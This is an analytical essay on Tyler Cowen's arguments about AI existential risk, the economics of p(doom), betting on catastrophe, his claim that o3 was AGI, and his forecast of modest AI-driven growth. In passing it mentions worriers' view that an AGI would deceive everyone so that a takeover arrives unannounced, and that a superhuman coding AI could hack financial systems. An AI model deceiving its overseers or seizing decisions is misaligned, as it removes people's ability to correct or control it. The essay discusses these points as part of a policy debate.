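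One defender of the project replied that people study other dangers this way too. Physics explains how a nuclear bomb works, but no equation predicts whether Iran's leaders will decide to build one, so analysts turn to experts and war games for that. Covid models also handled the virus better than they handled the public's behavior. The reply is fair, but Cowen can still make the narrower complaint that the worriers had not modeled the parts they could.

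His demand also fits badly with his radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, nobody should trust a model of them very much. One commenter on the challenge dismissed any such model as "pretense of knowledge." Cowen's best answer is that a model can be useful without being a forecast. He had told Hendrycks that models might help people find "outs," once somebody had specified the problem properly.

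### What economists have modeled

"Not a single model" was too strong even in 2023. Three years earlier, Aschenbrenner had modeled an economy in which growth raises the risk of extinction and spending on safety lowers it. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had shown formally how an AI that pursues an incomplete list of human wants will sacrifice whatever is missing from the list. Neither model covers the whole path from today's AI to extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, drew on both.

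They begin with a tree of their own. Let p₁ be the probability that AI arrives which does all economically valuable work better than people, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Even if its goals are good at first they may go wrong later, and p₄ is the probability that nobody can then correct them. This gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

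If every probability is set at 50%, the total is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner label that case "Radically Agnostic." Cowen could object that 50% is no more neutral than any other figure, and the same objection applies to Alexander's rule.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept, without claiming to know the real probabilities. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the new AI and by 30% a year with it, unless the AI kills everyone at the start, which happens with probability p. If W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W₁ is total welfare with a safe one, both discounted at 3% a year, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁, which is 0.28% in their baseline case.

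That number depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. In the baseline, welfare has a ceiling, however much people consume. If each doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of welfare, the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction. With a stronger version of the ceiling, the planner accepts a risk of only about 0.001%.

The result also depends on the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On the baseline assumptions, people already have 99.5% of the welfare they could ever have, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption is only 100 times subsistence, the same formula allows a risk of about 6%.

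Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, holds up better than the 0.28%. Even without a ceiling on welfare, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Starting from 100 times subsistence, the planner would still give up about 77%. These figures measure the value of removing the risk, but the model doesn't show how much a given amount of research would reduce it.

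Growiec and Prettner's paper isn't the model Cowen asked for in 2023, because it treats the risk as an assumption. They argue in prose, much as Hendrycks did, that competition will push companies to hand decisions to AI, but their equations represent the takeover only as p₂. After the takeover, neither customers nor contracts can restrain the AI. Readers can, however, find the assumption that drives the result and dispute it, which is much of what Cowen wanted from models.

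### Getting past the referees

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) on Marginal Revolution, Cowen praised a critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The critic, a blogger called titotal, objected that the forecasters had given about a 40% probability to a growth curve that is certain to reach infinity within a couple of years. To Cowen, the critique showed that they should have submitted their work to a journal, where referees could have raised such problems before publication. But the errors concerned how soon powerful AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Titotal also found them within about two months, faster than most journals would have.

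Growiec's experience shows how hard it can be to follow Cowen's advice to publish in journals. By his account, editors rejected his paper with Prettner seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal devoted to studying the future, told him that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal eventually sent the paper out for review but rejected it after one referee complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec's answer was that nobody can collect data on past cases of AI wiping out humanity. He thinks journals prefer empirical work so strongly that they are always behind, publishing studies of GPT-3 when people are already using GPT-5. He also suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors off.

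Growiec lists the paper as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, along with a 2024 article in another journal on the existential risk from AI. Economics journals are therefore not closed to the subject, but publication took about a year or more from the first public draft. The April 2026 version includes thanks to two anonymous reviewers, but it still gives the planner's limit as 0.0028% in one passage and 0.28% in another.

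Referees are good at finding mistakes like the ones titotal found. They can't supply evidence about superhuman AI that doesn't exist, so a rejection for lack of evidence is a weak reason to think an argument is wrong. Cowen had made his own case for going ahead in a blog post.

### Betting on disaster

Cowen also argues that anyone who expects a disaster should hold investments that gain from it. In October 2024 he informally debated some people worried about AI risk at a conference in Berkeley. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that many of them say there is no way to short the apocalypse (bet that it will make prices fall). He answered that things would get visibly worse first, so people who saw this coming could short some markets and send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering there for a few years before the end.

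Many of the worriers in Berkeley insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise because an AGI would deceive everyone. Cowen thought this was a damaging claim. He argued that if prices never fall in advance, then twenty more years of evidence and debate will not persuade even a few more investors. He asked why anyone should hold such a view now.

His conclusion doesn't follow, because investors might accept the worriers' argument and still bid share prices up. Suppose they come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of tripling company profits. If they are risk-neutral, they will value shares at 2.7 times as much as before (0.9 × 3).

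The science writer Tom Chivers made a similar point in 2026. He expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and in the less likely case that AI killed everyone, shorting would be pointless. Cowen replied that August in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on Marginal Revolution, that Chivers could keep most of his money in shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money put options. These contracts are cheap because they pay only if an asset crashes below a set price, well under today's. The buyer can't lose more than the purchase price, and Cowen suggested that a worrier who turned out to be wrong should think of it as a mistaken insurance policy.

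That deals with half of Chivers's objection, since someone who expects a boom can still insure against a crash. In response to the other half, Cowen wrote that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios have "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" at which the holder can cash in well before everyone dies.

The case for the puts depends on that claim. If a visible crash on the way to catastrophe has probability p in any given year, and the puts then pay M times what they cost, they break even on average when p × M = 1. For example, if a year's puts cost $5,000 and would pay $250,000, M is 50 and they break even when p is 2%.

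A worrier who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% a year would break even on the puts if every catastrophe started with a crash. If only a quarter of them do, p is 0.5%, and $5,000 of puts pays out $1,250 on average. If catastrophe comes without warning, the puts never pay, however likely it is. Puts would also pay in ordinary crashes, but their price already reflects those. Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, because money is more useful in bad times, but the holder has to survive long enough to use it.

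Even if AI causes visible trouble, puts pay off only if share prices fall. The index might keep rising if AI-run companies were making huge profits while people lost control of them. Someone who expects a crash at some point in the next 20 years may also have to buy new puts every year, at a total cost of $100,000 to $200,000 on Cowen's figures.

The commentator Matthew Yglesias wrote in September that people worried about AI mostly give him bullish investment advice (*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, 2026). They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend out-of-the-money call options, which pay if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the transformation matters more to an investor. In market terms, the opposite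 view is that AI is a bubble.

Cowen had already dismissed long positions as easy bets, because they earn normal returns even for people who are completely wrong. He is right that profits on Nvidia are no evidence of danger, and Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that the worriers' view was so hard to distinguish from optimism. But the market is also a poor test of the worriers' sincerity, because they and the enthusiasts have good reason to own the same shares until something goes visibly wrong.

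Cowen nevertheless suggested that the worriers don't buy the puts because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all." For that to follow, the worriers would have to agree with his claim about warning signs and have no better use for the money. Someone who expects a sudden end has no reason to buy puts, and someone who thinks research could prevent it might prefer to donate the $5,000. Many people also fail to insure against dangers they believe in.

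In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) used another model and found that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. Cowen's inference is strongest against a worrier who expects years of visible turmoil and falling markets before any catastrophe, has money to spare and still won't bet on that fall. Even then, it is evidence about that person's convictions, not about how dangerous AI is.

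## Why he expects slow growth from AI that he already calls AGI

Cowen expects AI to have a modest economic effect, though he rates the technology very highly. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that can search the web and use software tools while it reasons. That day, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI, "seriously." He gave no definition, saying that AGI might be like porn: "I know it when I see it." He dismissed benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and suggested asking o3 lots of questions and then considering how much smarter anyone had expected AGI to be.

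In the same post he wrote that AGI, however people define it, is "not much of a social event per se." He expected people to take a long time to learn to use it properly. He didn't expect the release to move securities prices much, because investors already knew that AI was progressing rapidly.

The next day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He had asked it why early paintings by David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought human experts did worse on such questions, and he had talked to the man at the center of the Burliuk market. But he conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

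### The critics of the o3 claim

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus complained that Cowen had ignored years of work on what AGI means, including definitions from the people who coined the term. The classic definition is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. Marcus also complained that Cowen hadn't explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. He cited a test in which o3 added whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time, and examples of it making things up. The essay is bitter about Cowen personally, but the complaint about the missing explanation is fair.

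Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is much more enthusiastic about AI, took a middle position. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Mollick called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a kind of "Jagged AGI," superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that users often needed expertise to tell which was which.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, showed how uneven o3's abilities were. It scored about 3%, while ordinary people averaged 60%. That is strong evidence that o3 lacked an ability most people have, though a high score wouldn't prove that a model was AGI. The gap closed quickly, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scoring about 85% in February 2026.

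The questions Cowen gives as examples help explain how he can call o3 AGI and still expect slow growth. A well-read person could answer each one in a short essay, and none required o3 to run a project for months or deal with an obstructive colleague. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI was much more demanding: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Systems that met it would change society almost by definition.

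The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor partly agree with Cowen. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because companies need decades to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize around a new technology. They wrote that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world more than it describes an AI system, since no AI can outperform medical researchers if society won't let it run trials on people. But they rejected Cowen's test, that people know AGI when they see it, because well-informed people who had looked at o3 disagreed about whether it was AGI. They are also less sure than Cowen that AI will transform the economy in the long run.

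### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen had estimated AI's effect on economic growth before o3 came out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the 2024 Progress Conference, a meeting about how to speed up economic and scientific progress, and published the conversation in January 2025. Patel asked why AI wouldn't bring growth of 20% a year or more, and Cowen answered that it would add something like half a percentage point.

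In the same interview he said he wouldn't be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts in less than three years. By his own account, o3 did so within months, but he kept his growth forecast. He thinks other things will limit growth, however good the models get.

Cowen's first reason is cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in 1800, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive. Sectors with slow productivity growth therefore take a growing share of spending. Cowen guessed that government consumption is 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that with nonprofits they make up about half. His total counts some spending twice, because public schools belong to both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits. He thought AI users would take perhaps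 30 years to replace the institutions that use it badly.

Cowen treats cost disease as one case of a general rule about inputs. If an economy gets much more intelligence and no more of anything else, extra intelligence becomes less valuable and the other inputs matter more. He told Patel that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) added the O-ring model. In some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team, and he expects that on teams of people and AIs, the worst performers will soon be the people. He also argued that a higher IQ raises wages only modestly, which suggests that more intelligence would not raise output dramatically.

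Cowen also expects regulation and energy supply to slow growth. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, the Food and Drug Administration still has to approve them. He thought a drug that once took 20 years might take 10, a great gain but one few people would notice in any given year. He said most countries are bad at expanding their energy supply, and that new American nuclear plants might be a decade or more away.

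When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen pointed at the audience and said, "Humans. Here they are." He expected a massive fight once AI began to change how the world looks, mostly from people who had prepared their children for a different world. He expected quieter resistance inside companies. He told Joel Hellermark, who runs the AI company Sana, that it is very hard to tell a 40-year-old that he will keep his job but must relearn all of it. As another example of the human bottleneck, he invited doubters to sit in on a university committee planning the use of AI in the curriculum.

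He also relied on evidence from markets. If people expected to be far richer in a few years, they would borrow and spend more now, and interest rates would rise. In 2024, he found rates and share prices "startlingly normal". He trusts AI researchers about what the models will do, but he sides with specialists on how technologies spread. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to be faster.

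In July 2025 he gave most of this argument in one answer, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). The stronger AI gets, he said, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you." The constraints might be energy, regulation, missing data, slow institutions or "human stupidity."

### The arithmetic

Cowen told Patel that an extra half point of annual growth would "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years. Over 35 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies income by 2.0, growth of 2.5% by 2.4, and growth of 20% by about 590. The extra half point would therefore make people about 19% richer than they would otherwise be, which is about what nine more years of 2% growth would add. That gain in income falls short of transforming the world, so his claim makes more sense if the main benefits are ones that GDP measures poorly, such as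 longer lives.

Dividing the economy into fast and slow halves does not produce his figure either. If one half grew 10% a year and the other 2%, the whole economy would at first grow 6%. It would start at 2.5% only if the fast half grew 3%.

Growth would slow from 6%, though, because statisticians weight each sector by what people spend on it. When one half's output grows much faster, its prices fall relative to the other's. Suppose relative prices have to fall about 2% for buyers to take each extra 1% of relative output. The fast half then has to cut its relative prices by about 14% a year, and its share of spending shrinks even as its output soars:

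| Year | Fast half's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 32% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 35 | 7% | 2.5% |

Growth reaches Cowen's figure only after 35 years, by which time income has risen 3.7-fold, an average of 3.8% a year. Cost disease can slow a boom to ordinary growth, but it takes decades. To get half a percentage point from the beginning, Cowen also needs the sectors that adopt AI readily to gain much less than 10% a year from it, so his forecast depends mostly on the human bottlenecks.

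### Patel's workers and Mowshowitz's objection

Patel disputed the bottleneck argument, saying that cost disease arises because workers are scarce and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. He cited a post by Alex Tabarrok on the scarcity of very able people. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has 164,000 of them to divide among chipmaking, finance and everything else, and AI could supply a thousand times more.

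Cowen disagreed with Tabarrok's post. He said that success depends on a rare bundle of traits, only one of which is intelligence. Patel replied that AIs would also be conscientious and would write the best reports the FDA had ever seen. Cowen accepted that they would be smart and conscientious, but he did not accept that this would do away with clinical trials.

Patel then asked what would happen if the world's population doubled, and Cowen wasn't sure that economic growth would noticeably change. He agreed that a world with a tenth as many people could not support today's economy, but argued that shrinking can destroy an organization while growing doesn't help it in proportion. That is true of many companies, but Patel seems to have been asking whether a smaller world could have developed this far. If it could not, population matters more than Cowen allowed.

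Patel's best historical example was China, which grew about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took over. Cowen answered that China started from about $200 a head and is still a middle-income country. Patel said people in the future will think of today's Americans as equally poor. China shows that a huge society can build, retrain and reorganize at that speed, which counts against the idea that people can't adapt fast enough. But China was largely copying technology and methods that already worked elsewhere. AI would have to invent new ones, and people would have to learn by trial and error how to use them.

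Mowshowitz thought the forecast made sense only if AI progress largely fizzled and AI remained a tool for people to use. He called Cowen's view of diminishing returns the "Lump of Intelligence" fallacy, after the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He accepted energy as a plausible bottleneck but noted that an economy straining its energy supply would already be growing a lot. He had also noticed that Cowen sometimes expects AI to be powerful enough to make one country dominant, which is hard to reconcile with half a percentage point of growth.

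Cowen denies assuming that AI will fizzle, and wrote in the February essay that none of his views came from pessimism about the models. Mowshowitz's objection still applies to the O-ring argument, which holds only where AIs have to work with people. Cowen made an exception for specialized calculations that machines do alone. But he had told Reid Hoffman that ownerless bots would earn money and multiply, and an economy of such bots would be a much larger exception. It would still need land, power and permits, but bodies such as faculty senates could not delay it.

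### Clark's range and Jones's weak links

On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that might be expected to promise more, forecast US growth of only 3% to 5% in ten years. Cowen put the current average at 2.2%, so the extra half a percentage point he expects would bring growth to about 2.7%, just below the 3% in Clark's pessimistic case. He gave 5% as his upper bound and called forecasts of 20 or 30% absurd.

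Clark's reasons were close to Cowen's. AI speeds up only a small part of the economy, and large parts such as health care adopt new things slowly. He was especially doubtful about the physical world, where AI developers keep running into thousands of small problems. He had just read about robot hands that succeeded 60% of the time at best, and said he wouldn't let a robot butler with that record hold his baby. He said that robots that could build factories at a high compounding rate would prove him wrong, and admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI progress.

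The Stanford economist Charles Jones has turned this kind of reasoning into a model in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones (2026) starts from the fact that US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the computer arrived. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Jones calls such tasks weak links, and expects growth to accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of them. Even Cowen's half point would be a departure from the long-run 2% rate if it lasted.

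Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and Jones calculated in slides for a Stanford reunion that an infinite supply of it would make Americans only 2% richer. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, highlighted an estimate that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

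Estimates like these depend heavily on how easily people can substitute one input for another. Economists measure this with an elasticity, σ, which is below 1 when there are weak links. In the standard formula, an infinite supply of inputs with a share s of the economy multiplies GDP by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table above uses a σ of 0.5. At that value, an infinite supply of software raises GDP by 2%, but an infinite supply of half of all inputs doubles it. If σ is 0.2, an infinite supply of the same half raises GDP by only 19%. Nobody knows the right σ for AI that does most office work, because no economy has had such AI.

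Jones's simulations, from work with Christopher Tonetti, vary even more. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth rises from 2% to 3% over many decades, and output in 2040 is only 4% above the old trend. Cowen's extra half point a year, if it began in 2026, would put output 7% above the trend, so he is slightly more bullish. If every task instead improves as fast as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% before 2055. Jones concluded that growth could "explode — but slowly!" Both simulations include weak links, so growth depends on how fast machines take them over.

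Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, listed what the model leaves out. New ideas in the model help all tasks alike, though innovators have strong reasons to work on bottlenecks. The model also doesn't include AI speeding up AI research in particular, or digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Patel made much the same points. Coey admitted that suggesting such additions is far easier than building them into a model.

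Unlike Cowen, Jones also concludes that slow growth from AI is no reason to expect its harms to come slowly. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. For example, someone with an AI that is superhuman at programming could hack the financial system or a virology lab without waiting for institutions to change.

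### The evidence from 2026

Cowen repeated his forecast at an AI conference in New York in May 2026. According to the organizer's summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said AI would raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. He expected AI to change jobs and status radically without causing mass unemployment, and thought elite professionals might lose out.

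He sounded more confident in July, when he interviewed Daron Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler. He said that productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point in the computer boom of 1995 to 1998, and that he would be "shocked" if AI didn't do at least as much. The year before, half a point had been "very much a guess" in the middle of his range; now he treated it as close to a minimum. He still completely rejected the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates."

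Acemoglu argued in a 2024 paper that AI would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. Cowen pointed out that Anthropic was now a trillion-dollar company and asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise his estimate. Acemoglu said he would go up a little, "but not radically." He said the models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed slowly. He thought AI agents might change that. He expected one or two years of very rapid growth between 2024 and 2034, and said the 1990s boom had come after 20 years of investment.

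The official figures don't yet settle the matter. Output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But it grew 2.1% over the whole year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6%. Earlier in the year, the bureau reported that growth had averaged 2.2% since the current business cycle began, three years before ChatGPT's release.

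Productivity growth has not visibly sped up. The half-point increase Cowen forecasts would be easy to miss, since the quarterly rate moves by several points (it was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025), and it will take years of data to distinguish his forecast from no effect at all. An explosion in growth would be much harder to miss, and Cowen has so far been right that there wouldn't be one, even though AI models improved enormously over the same period.
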